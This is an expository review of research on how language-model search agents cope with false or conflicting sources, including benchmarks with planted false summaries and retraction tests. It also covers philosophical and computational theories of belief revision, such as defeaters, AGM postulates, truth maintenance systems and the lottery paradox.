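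### One false summary against many records

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests the opposite situation, in which a single false document competes with a larger body of true evidence. Each of its 100 tasks has two chains of records, and either chain is enough to work out the answer, though no single record states it. The researchers ran every task twice, once with only the true records and unrelated background documents, and once with an added summary that looks ordinary but directly states a wrong answer.

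In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It has to match supplier codes to names, check when the certificates expired, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. This chain of evidence leads to Brindle Components, as does a second chain through payment and gate records. The added summary, a short trade review, names Orison Fabrication instead.

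The results below are averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the false summary's answer on tasks it had solved without the summary.

| Model | Accuracy without summary | Accuracy with summary | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
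| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that did well on the original tasks. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points, but it had solved few of the original tasks. The drop is not limited to one agent design, since GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell from 70% to 22% in MiroFlow, a different research program.

In one GPT-5.4 run that the researchers examined in detail, the agent still found at least one relevant true record on every task when the false summary was present. But it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it found a complete chain of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. The source's apparent authority mattered less than one might expect. Among the tasks it had solved, the agent switched to the false answer on 84% when the claim appeared in a trade review, 83% when it appeared in an official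 audit report, and 54% when it appeared in a hesitant anonymous forum post.

When GPT-5.4 was given every record and did not have to search, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false summary and 91 with it. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from how the agent searched and when it stopped.

Other search agents also have trouble with false documents. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced agents' search results with documents of controlled quality. One small agent, SpiqaDR, declined to answer 38% of questions when the documents were irrelevant, but only 15% when they were relevant and false. Obvious warning signs also had little effect on some agents. Search-R1, for example, answered about as readily when the documents seemed to come from disreputable websites. Its answers were still mostly right because those documents contained true information, but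 an agent that ignores such signs has less protection when the information is false.

### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can give a false answer because it never finds the evidence against it, or because it finds the evidence and does not use it. The *DRNOISE* researchers express the overall chance of the false answer as

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

Here *r* is the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops, δ₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer if it doesn't find one, and δ₁ is the chance that it gives the false answer even if it does. If *r* is 0.3, δ₀ is 0.9 and δ₁ is 0.1, the agent gives the false answer 66% of the time, almost always in runs where it never found a refutation.

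Three of GPT-5.4's runs illustrate both problems. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, when the records it had found still fit either answer. In another, it named a branch office with a working battery system even though it had found a record listing that system as under maintenance. In the third, it found a record showing that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 arrived at 12:06. It found the same record again two searches later and still chose Rook as the supplier with no late deliveries. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each problem is.

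The researchers also prove how often an agent is guaranteed to find a refutation under certain assumptions. Suppose a refutation takes *m* stages. To rule out Orison Fabrication, for instance, the agent might first find the supplier's code, then its shipments, then a late arrival time. Before each search, the agent has at most a chance *s* of stopping. If it continues, the search has at least a chance *p* of completing a stage. With unlimited searches, the chance of finding the refutation is at least

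$$\left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s+(1-s)p}\right)^m$$

If an agent has three stages to complete, it might stop with probability 0.2 at each step and, if it doesn't stop, make progress with probability 0.5. Its chance of making progress at each step is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and in the remaining cases it stays where it is. Steps where nothing changes don't affect the odds, and the agent is twice as likely to make progress as to stop, so it completes each stage with probability 2/3 and all three with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%.

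Raising the search limit would hardly help this agent, because it usually stops before reaching the limit. The guaranteed rate is 29.3% with ten searches and only 29.6% with no limit. Halving the agent's chance of stopping to 0.1 would raise the guaranteed rate to about 55%. These are worst-case figures for assumed values of *s* and *p*. The researchers did not measure either value in real agents, which may do better than the guaranteed rate.

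GPT-5.4 solved many more tasks when it was told to verify the evidence. In the run that the researchers examined, it solved only 12 of the 100 tasks with the false summary present. A general instruction to check the answer against the documents and keep searching raised this to 28. It solved 67 when a more specific prompt warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to trust the underlying records if they disagreed. Requiring at least two supporting records raised the number to 64.

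The specific prompts describe the trap the researchers set, so they would probably help less against an unfamiliar one. They also work here because the records are always right. In practice, a carefully corrected summary can be more accurate than a log that someone filled in from memory. But the large improvement suggests that an agent should check a convenient answer against the evidence it is supposed to be based on.

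### Recency, reliability and format

An agent that cannot trace a claim to its origin may rely on simpler cues, such as a source's date or a warning about its quality. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on such cues. Each model read a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion, then predicted whether a risk level would be high or low. The researchers generated the data so that exactly one source was right.

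In some cases, the two sources covered different periods, and the more recent one was always right. The models favored it fairly consistently. In other cases, the unreliable source had a clear sign of poor quality, either half its measurements missing or a note that the observations were incomplete or corrupted. The models responded less consistently to these signs. They also tended to give more weight to whatever came last in the prompt.

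Forecasts from an outside tool misled the models most. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, so its forecast was not independent evidence. Yet when the forecast contradicted the observations, some models followed it nearly every time, especially if it came last. The data were artificial and larger models might do better, but agents constantly receive tool results of this kind.

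Recency was a good guide in this experiment because the researchers made the newer source correct. On the web, a new article may repeat an old error, so an agent should care more about when the underlying observation was made than when the page was published. For example, a report published today from January's delivery records can't correct an observation made in March.

The format of a claim can also influence models. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models passages of text together with short database facts. When both sources were correct, GPT-5.1's answers exactly matched the right answer on 87% of questions in one part of the test. This fell to 52% when the text was wrong and to 32% when the database facts were wrong. Most models did better when asked to list every plausible answer and explain the support for each before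 choosing one.

### Conflicts with no single answer

Some conflicts remain even when every record is accurate. Agents that keep notes about a user across conversations often meet this problem, because people's preferences depend on the situation and change over time. For *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such cases about 40 invented people. In 193 cases a preference depended on context that the request left out, in 121 the person's behaviour kept changing, and in the other 227, sources disagreed with no clear reason to prefer one. For example, a user might need to file an insurance claim when a written policy conflicts with a spoken exception, and it is unclear whether anyone had the authority to grant it.

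Since there was no single right answer, the researchers had two other models score each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking useful questions and keeping to the recorded facts. The best of the five models tested averaged below 15 out of 20. All five were better at noticing conflicts than at asking about them. When a person's behaviour kept changing, the models repeated the history accurately but gave advice as if the latest habit would last.

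Simple rules did not solve the problem. The researchers tried always following the latest behaviour, the majority of the records, or a fixed ranking of sources. Each rule picks one answer regardless of why the records differ. In 28% of the cases where the researchers applied the majority rule, the records were tied, so there was no majority to follow.

The researchers instead have the agent first choose one of six responses: commit to an answer, give an answer for each possible situation, ask the user, verify a source, wait, or suggest a trial that is easy to reverse. The agent should choose the least cautious response that the evidence supports, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. This made the confidence of all three models tested more appropriate, but other improvements varied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved overall.

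An agent can't weigh conflicting sources if its notes don't preserve the conflict. If the notes contain the spoken exception but not the written policy, the agent has no reason to check which one applies. Yang and colleagues tested four programs that extract notes from past conversations. The best preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases and the worst in 46.2%.

### Grading how agents handle conflict

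A correct final answer does not show that an agent weighed its sources well. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, propose grading the use of evidence separately. A grader reads the question, the documents and the answer, and works through six checks:

1. A central claim in the answer cites a relevant document that exists.
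2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. That support comes from at least two independent origins.
4. If the documents disagree, the answer acknowledges the conflict.
5. The answer states which source supports which side or, if the sources agree, claims no more and no less than they support.
6. In a conflict, the answer takes account of the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

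The score is the number of the first check that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes all of them. The researchers scored 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the cited support did not come from independent origins. Another 12.5% overlooked a conflict, and only 33.2% passed every check that applied.

These scores measure how an answer uses the documents, not whether it is true. The checks can also be too strict. If a manager asks what a supply contract requires, citing the contract is enough, but an answer that cites only the contract fails the second check. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to score higher on these checks, raising its average from 2.83 to 4.19. The training did not reward factual accuracy, so the higher scores do not show that the answers became more accurate.

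### When to leave a disagreement open

An agent should leave a disagreement unresolved when the remaining doubt could change the user's decision and the agent cannot reduce it with reasonable effort. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether the three articles about Supplier C are independent and, given everything it has read, considers copying and independence equally likely. The claim then has a probability of about 58%, the average of 86% and 29%. A fourth article of unknown origin would not help much. Finding out whether the first three share a source would move the probability to 86% or 29%, so the agent should try that first. If it can't find out, it should tell the manager that the answer depends on whether the articles are independent.

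When sources differ only in what they measure, such as when one counts late orders and another totals the days of delay, the agent should give both results and ask which one the user wants, as it would with an unclear request. When two qualified inspectors disagree about the same parts, the agent should report both verdicts, because averaging them would produce a conclusion that neither inspector reached.

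But an agent should not give both sides of every contradiction equal weight in its answer. In the *DRNOISE* example, complete records show that Brindle Components met both conditions, while the trade review names Orison Fabrication without evidence. Presenting the two suppliers as equally plausible would mislead the manager. The agent should name Brindle and, if the manager is likely to see the review, explain why it is wrong.

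A 58% chance that Supplier C is the most punctual may be enough for a small trial order, but not for an exclusive three-year contract. The trial order would also show how punctual the supplier is. Before recommending a supplier for an exclusive contract, the agent should report the disagreement and ask for the original delivery records.

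## Rules for withdrawing and revising a conclusion

When the original delivery records arrive, they may show that Supplier C was often late in March, which gives the agent a reason to believe that C was not the most punctual supplier. Or they may show only that the three articles praising C used February's figures by mistake. The agent then loses its reason for believing that C was the most punctual, but gains no reason to believe that it wasn't. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out rules for both cases, mostly before language models existed.

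### Two kinds of defeater

The agent's conclusion about Supplier C was defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument defeasible if it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, which means its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Defeasible reasoning lacks this property, called monotonicity, because new information can undo a conclusion even if every original premise remains true.

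A defeater is information that gives a reason to withdraw a conclusion. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, someone sees an object that looks red and then learns that red lights are shining on it. The object may still be red, since red things also look red in red light, but its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is.

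The mistake over February's figures is an undercutting defeater, because Supplier C may still have been the most punctual in March. The agent should go back to having no opinion, unless it has other evidence. If it treated the mistake as a refutation, it might remove a good supplier from the list.

New information can also defeat a defeater. If the agent learns that the figures were for March after all and only the heading was wrong, the articles support the claim again. Pollock represents such chains as a graph whose nodes are steps of inference. A step is undefeated if all the steps it depends on are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated. It is defeated if any step it depends on is defeated or if it has an undefeated defeater.

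These two rules do not settle every case. Suppose one friend says it is raining and another, equally reliable, says it is sunny. The reports contradict each other, and the agent has no other reason to prefer either one. Pollock calls this collective defeat and concludes that one should believe neither. But both reports can still cast doubt on other conclusions. If a third friend says the streets are dry, the agent can't ignore the report of rain just because it is already in dispute.

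### The AGM theory

The AGM theory, named after its three authors, describes how a whole body of beliefs should change, whatever the reasons behind each belief. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave it its standard form. A set of sentences *K* represents the agent's beliefs and contains everything that follows logically from them. The theory has three operations for a sentence *p*:

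- Expansion, written *K* + *p*, adds *p* and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and adds nothing.
- Revision, written *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first gives up the opposite of *p* and then adds *p*:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The hard part of revising a conclusion is deciding which beliefs to give up. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database which holds that all European swans are white, that the bird in a trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is in Europe. It follows that the bird is white, but the bird turns out to be black. The agent must give up at least one of the four beliefs, and logic does not determine which. If the agent gives up the rule about swans, it must also decide whether to keep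 the weaker rule that all European swans except this one are white.

In AGM theory, an agent chooses which beliefs to give up using an ordering called epistemic entrenchment. The agent holds a belief more firmly the more useful it is for inquiry. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the agent might doubt that the bird is a swan before doubting that European swans are white.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists six basic postulates for revision. "Cn" stands for all the logical consequences of a set.

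| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The new set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
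| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is | The agent does not end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Rewording the information makes no difference |

Success is the most controversial of the six. An agent that applied it to every web page would believe the false trade review about Orison Fabrication upon reading it. The agent could avoid this by adding only the sentence "the review names Orison", but it would then need some other method to decide whether the review is right. The theory therefore applies only after the agent has weighed its sources.

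### The dispute over recovery

Contraction has its own postulates, and philosophers have argued most about the one called recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Under the recovery rule, if the agent gives up *p* and later adds it back, all its old beliefs must return. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader no longer believes that she had any children. When a reliable source later says that she did have a child, recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was a novel.

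The problem arises because *K* contains every consequence of the reader's beliefs, including "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". This sentence does not by itself imply that she had a child, so contraction under the recovery postulate keeps it. When the reader later learns that she had a child, the reader must again conclude that she had a son. An agent could make the same mistake whenever it discards a whole source and later confirms one general point from it.

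The recovery postulate is difficult to drop. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson studied a method that takes the largest parts of *K* that do not imply *p*, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. They proved that the contraction methods of this type are exactly those that satisfy the six basic postulates, including recovery. Researchers can avoid recovery by working with a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs that the agent holds explicitly. The reader would cross "son" and "daughter" off the list, and adding "a child" later would not restore them.

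The basic postulates also cover only a single revision, while an agent revises repeatedly. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) restates four postulates that Darwiche and Pearl proposed in 1997 for repeated revision. Under one of them, if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had after hearing only the second. This can discard too much. Suppose an inspector reports that both parts in a shipment passed, then corrects this to say that the first part failed. An agent with no earlier views about the parts would stop believing that the second part passed, although the correction gave it no reason to doubt that.

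### Truth maintenance

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle took a different approach with the truth maintenance system, a program that stores beliefs along with the reasons for them. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes each belief as a node that is "in" if the system currently holds it and "out" if not. A reason lists the nodes that must be in, any nodes that must be out, and the node it supports. A node is in only if a noncircular chain of valid reasons supports it.

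Suppose the purchasing agent has recorded four reasons:

1. The delivery log supports "Supplier B was the most punctual".
2. The gate records independently support "Supplier B was the most punctual".
3. "Supplier B was the most punctual" and "the manager means on time" together support "recommend B".
4. "Recommend B" supports "draft an order with B".

The table shows what happens when the agent withdraws the two sets of records one after the other and then restores one.

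| Change | B was the most punctual | The manager means on time | Recommend B | Draft an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In | In | In | In |
| Withdraw the delivery log | In | In | In | In |
| Withdraw the gate records too | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Restore the gate records | In | In | In | In |

Withdrawing the log changes no conclusion, because the gate records still support the claim. If the gate records are withdrawn too, the system withdraws the claim, along with the recommendation and the order that depended on it. It keeps its conclusion about what the manager meant, which has separate support. The system stores all four reasons throughout, so it can restore the withdrawn conclusions without working them out again.

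A node can be out without being false. "Supplier B was not the most punctual" would be a separate node with its own reasons. This makes the system well suited to support withdrawal, in which the agent takes back a piece of evidence without asserting that it is false. The ban on circular support also prevents two articles that cite only each other from keeping each other in.

The list of nodes that must be out lets the system make assumptions. *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions* (Doyle, 1983) reads such a reason as "*A* without *B* gives *C*". An agent might record that a delivery log, without any sign that staff filled it in from memory, gives correct dates. If such a sign turns up, the system marks the dates as out, along with everything that depends on them. This is one way to represent an undercutting defeater.

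A truth maintenance system doesn't process the meaning of its nodes, so another program must report when two of them conflict. The system then traces the conflict back to an assumption and withdraws that assumption. If the conflict doesn't rest on any assumptions, the system keeps both beliefs, so truth maintenance, unlike the AGM theory, does not guarantee consistency.

### Beliefs that have lost their reasons

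The two approaches differ most over a belief that has lost its last supporting reason but that nothing contradicts. A truth maintenance system drops it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that people may go on believing something until they have a special reason to stop. In the AGM theory, the outcome depends on entrenchment. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the agent gives up the first belief, these three beliefs alone don't determine whether it should keep the third, because Oscar may wear the hat only because of rain, or he may wear it every day. The AGM theory has to include this information in the entrenchment ordering, whereas a truth maintenance system would record it as a reason.

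Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no theory can describe revision correctly using only a set of beliefs and the logical relations between them, because revision also depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that an object is red because it looks red, and then learns that red lights are shining on it. The two beliefs are logically consistent, so if the agent had no earlier belief about the lighting, the vacuity postulate requires it to add the new belief and keep the old one. Under Pollock's theory, the agent should instead give up the belief that the object is red. An AGM theorist could reply that the agent must already have believed that the lighting was normal, in which case the postulate does not apply, but a working agent seldom writes down assumptions of that kind.

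Gärdenfors objected in 1990 that keeping track of reasons takes far more effort than it saves, since people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Experiments also suggest that people forget their reasons and often keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful program need not imitate people, and that an entrenchment ordering detailed enough to replace the reasons would probably take as much work to update. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, add that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case and that the theory gives little guidance on where the ordering should come from.

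Agents have more reason than people to record why they hold a belief, because they rely on web pages, guesses and faulty tools, and will probably have to withdraw evidence often. Some beliefs may still be worth keeping after their sources are lost. Doyle shows that a truth maintenance system can keep them just by giving each one a default reason, which holds until someone directly challenges the belief.

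### What degrees of belief add

The AGM theory and truth maintenance treat a belief as either held or not held, while Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change the belief's probability. The coding agent that gave its repair a 60% chance of being right raised this to 82% after the repair passed its tests. If the agent then discovers that the tests ran on an old copy of the code, a pass was equally likely whether or not the repair worked, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 60%. A rebutting defeater, such as a user's report that the fault is still there, could lower it well below 60%.

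To make the first correction, the agent must know that the tests caused the rise. The 82% figure does not contain that information, so an agent that reasons with probabilities also needs a record of its evidence.

Degrees of belief also combine differently from the strengths in Pollock and Gillies' theory, where an argument is as strong as its weakest step. If the agent's assumptions about the meaning, the records and the inference have strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the argument has a strength of 0.8. Multiplied as probabilities, they gave 0.684. Ten further steps at 0.95 would leave the strength at 0.8 but cut the probability that every step holds to about 0.41, so the weakest-link rule does not account for the risk that builds up over a long trajectory. Where several arguments support one conclusion, Pollock and Gillies count only the strongest. Three independent articles would then give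 no more support than the strongest one alone, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply their likelihood ratios.

### The lottery paradox

Probabilities alone do not determine when an agent should accept a conclusion outright. The simplest rule is the Lockean thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines as the view that an agent should believe a proposition if and only if its degree of belief in it exceeds a threshold.

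The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced, shows the problem with believing every claim whose probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 99%, and a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, so the agent should believe of each one that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the agent knows that one will. Raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold *t* below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets creates the same contradiction.

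The agent could avoid the contradiction by believing of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. But it would then have to give up the rule that someone who believes two things may also believe that both are true, and almost every chain of reasoning uses that rule. Pollock treats the lottery as another case of collective defeat. The argument that any one ticket will lose is no better than the arguments about the others, so the agent should conclude only that each is very unlikely to win.

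Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, also consider the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that some are probably wrong. The same problem can arise in an agent's report. If the report contains 100 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. Withdrawing every claim would be absurd. Learning that 99 of them are true would not make the last one less likely, as it would for claims that each ticket in a lottery will lose. The agent can reasonably assert each claim while warning that the report probably contains an error.

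### Accepting a conclusion for a purpose

Pollock argues that nobody should believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, because someone who did would never buy one, whatever the prize. A $1 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars, for example, has an expected return of $1,000, which is a reason to buy it. But the holder of an ordinary ticket can sensibly leave the prize out of next month's budget. The holder accepts that the ticket will lose for the purpose of budgeting but not for deciding whether to buy it, much as Bratman describes.

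The stakes set the bar for acting on a conclusion, as they did for the coding agent's repair. If being right gains *G* and being wrong loses *L*, compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If erasing the wrong database would do 1,000 times as much harm as erasing the right one would do good, the agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure that it has the right one.

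An agent should keep the probabilities behind the conclusions it accepts. Suppose a folder holds 100 files and the agent knows that exactly one is needed, but not which. Deleting an unneeded file adds 1 point, and losing the needed one subtracts 50. Each file has a 99% chance of being unneeded, so each deletion adds 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 points on average, and deleting everything adds 49. Making a backup first would subtract 10 points but raise the total to 89, because someone could restore the needed file. An agent that had kept only the conclusion that each file was unneeded would see no reason to make a backup.

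Evenly balanced evidence also calls for different actions in different situations. Pollock compares choosing between two equally good picnic sites with choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. Picking a site at random is better than having no picnic, but treating a patient for the wrong disease may be worse than waiting. In both cases, the agent should record that it doesn't know and decide separately what to do. Doyle adds that an agent that acts "for the time being as if" something were true must correct any mistake that comes to light.

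### Provisional concepts

All these theories are about which sentences to believe from a fixed set. But an agent may also have to revise the concepts that the sentences use. Suppose it counts a delivery as on time if the lorry arrives by the agreed date, and then finds that Supplier B often sends half an order on that date and the rest a week later. Its beliefs about the arrivals may all be true, but its concept of an on-time delivery does not settle how to count a split order.

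tsvibt (2023), in *Provisionality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea of revision to any "mental element", including concepts. An element is provisional when it is appropriate to treat it as open to revision. This is a claim about how a mind ought to treat the element, so a concept can be provisional even if the mind treats it as final. Uncertainty is one source of provisionality. Another is inexplicitness, when a mind uses something that it has not spelled out well enough to connect with everything relevant. The agent's concept of "on time" was inexplicit in this sense. The essay also calls some elements essentially provisional, meaning that they remain open to revision however much the mind corrects them.

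An agent could limit itself to reconsidering the few definitions that affect its answer. Reconsidering every word at every step could require enormous extra processing, as one reader objected. In a truth maintenance system, the agent could store "on time means that the whole order has arrived" as a node, so that changing the definition would flag every ranking that depended on it. The AGM postulates do not cover a change in the language itself, and Bayes' rule gives no initial probability to a definition that the agent had not thought of.

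### Applying the theories to an agent

The theories suit different kinds of doubt, as the supplier example shows.

| Doubt | What the agent learns | What it should revise |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | By "reliable" the manager meant few defects | Replace the reading and withdraw what rested on it, but keep the delivery records |
| Factual | The carriers' invoices show that Supplier B was late | Give up or lower its belief that B was on time (rebutting) |
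| Factual | Staff filled in the dates from memory | Withdraw the support that the dates gave (undercutting) |
| Inferential | Missing orders leave no delivery record | Withdraw the step from the records to the ranking, but keep the records (undercutting) |

The AGM theory best fits the second row, where one statement contradicts another. In the other rows, the agent needs to withdraw support, which is easier if it has recorded what depends on what. Bayes' rule can handle the last three rows if the agent has a probability for every possibility involved, including the possibility that records are missing.

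Each theory assumes something that a language model by itself does not have. The AGM theory requires a definite set of beliefs and an ordering of them. A model has no such set, and asking it what it believes is a poor substitute. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence can change when someone rewords the question, which conflicts with the spirit of extensionality. Bayes' rule requires coherent probabilities, but the models Freedman and Toni tested often lacked them.

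Pollock's graph and Doyle's system need explicit links between conclusions and reasons. An agent's context usually contains both, but in chronological text that doesn't reliably mark which sentences depend on which. A withdrawn claim also stays in the context unless a program removes it, so the model reads both the claim and its withdrawal at every later step. Software outside the model can keep a list of beliefs and the reasons for them, provided that a person or program enters the links correctly.

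## Whether language models revise when they should

An agent without software to track its reasons relies on the language model to reread the context and work out which conclusions still hold. The model can mistakenly keep a conclusion that has lost its support or drop one that still has support. If the delivery log is withdrawn, the recommendation of Supplier B should stand if the gate records also rank B first, but it should change if they rank Supplier A first. A fair test needs both cases, because a model that changed its answer whenever evidence was withdrawn would get a perfect score if the answer always had to change.

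### Withdrawing one of several reasons

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests for both errors. In the simplest task, a model chooses among three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if none has priority, the highest score wins. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model should choose B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, which has the highest score. In a matching case, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

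All ten open-weight models almost always chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. The researchers also adapted three existing tests: bAbI, which tests keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which test logical inference. The table shows the models' average accuracy when they answered directly and when they wrote a brief reason first.

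| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and score | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get these cases right by mistake. If it ruled B out entirely when B lost priority, then picked the better of the other two, it would be right every time the answer should change and wrong every time it should stay the same. Qwen3-14B came close to this, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stay. In some of their written reasons, models made the same mistake, comparing only the two candidates that had never had priority. But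 Llama-3.1-8B scored above 90% in both situations, so even small models don't all make this error.

The other three tasks are harder to interpret because the models often got the first answer wrong, so a low score after the withdrawal can reflect poor logic as well as poor revision. On bAbI, unlike the other tasks, the models that answered directly did worse when the answer should change.

Writing a brief reason first helped the models a good deal, but on the priority task they still dropped about a quarter of the answers they should have kept. Instructions helped much less. Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, which raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. On the priority task the gain was 8.6 points, but a general instruction to be accurate raised accuracy by 7.0, so most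 of the benefit there probably did not come from mentioning the remaining evidence.

Fine-tuning the same five models on each task worked far better. Average accuracy when the answer should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, and every model scored at least 98.8% on the priority task. But models trained only on the priority task gained 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three, and on FOLIO their accuracy fell by 3.6 points when the answer should change. The training may therefore have taught the models the patterns of each task more than a general habit of checking what support remains.

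The largest of the ten models has 32 billion parameters, and most date from 2025 or earlier, so current frontier models may do much better. But the tests were easier than an agent's work in one respect, because the researchers told the models exactly which piece of evidence they were withdrawing.

### Keeping a conclusion after an exception

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found that many models made the opposite error of keeping conclusions that new facts had overturned. Their program generates conversations about invented things with names such as "Kitylu", so that a model can't answer from memory. Each conversation starts with general rules and a claim, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model must say whether the claim holds by answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". In the part of the test about default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, it must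 also say whether the fact strengthened, weakened or didn't affect the claim.

For turns where the model's previous answer was "yes", the researchers took its accuracy when the new fact supported the claim and subtracted its accuracy when the new fact defeated the claim. They also counted how often a model kept its initial answer in parts of a conversation where the right answer changed. The table gives both results for default rules.

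| Model | Accuracy gap, supporting minus defeating facts | Kept initial answer when it should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 points | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 points | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 points | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 1 point | 3% |

GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, answered correctly after only 3.5% of the facts that defeated a claim it had accepted. It was correct more often after facts that supported the claim, and Sadhu and colleagues call this gap confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a belief more readily than evidence against it. But a model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points, so the gap alone doesn't show whether a model favors supporting evidence or is reluctant to change any answer.

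That reluctance is useful when new information is irrelevant. In conversations about branching categories, some facts concerned a branch unrelated to the claim. GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of these facts, while Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36%.

Some models correctly described a fact's effect on a claim but did not apply it when judging the claim. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, yet its answer about the claim was right after only 20.3% of them. The labels also depended on question order, with Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct labels falling from 97.0% to 26.4% when the researchers asked about the effect before the claim. An agent may therefore accurately note that a new record "weakens the case for Supplier B" without reconsidering its recommendation.

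The priority task and the default rules probably produce opposite errors because they present the change differently. Withdrawing B's priority names the favoured candidate and the reason for choosing it, which can look like a hint that the answer is wrong. In the default-rule conversations about invented things, the model has to follow a chain of rules to work out that a new fact matters. Both experiments included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, so differences between models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

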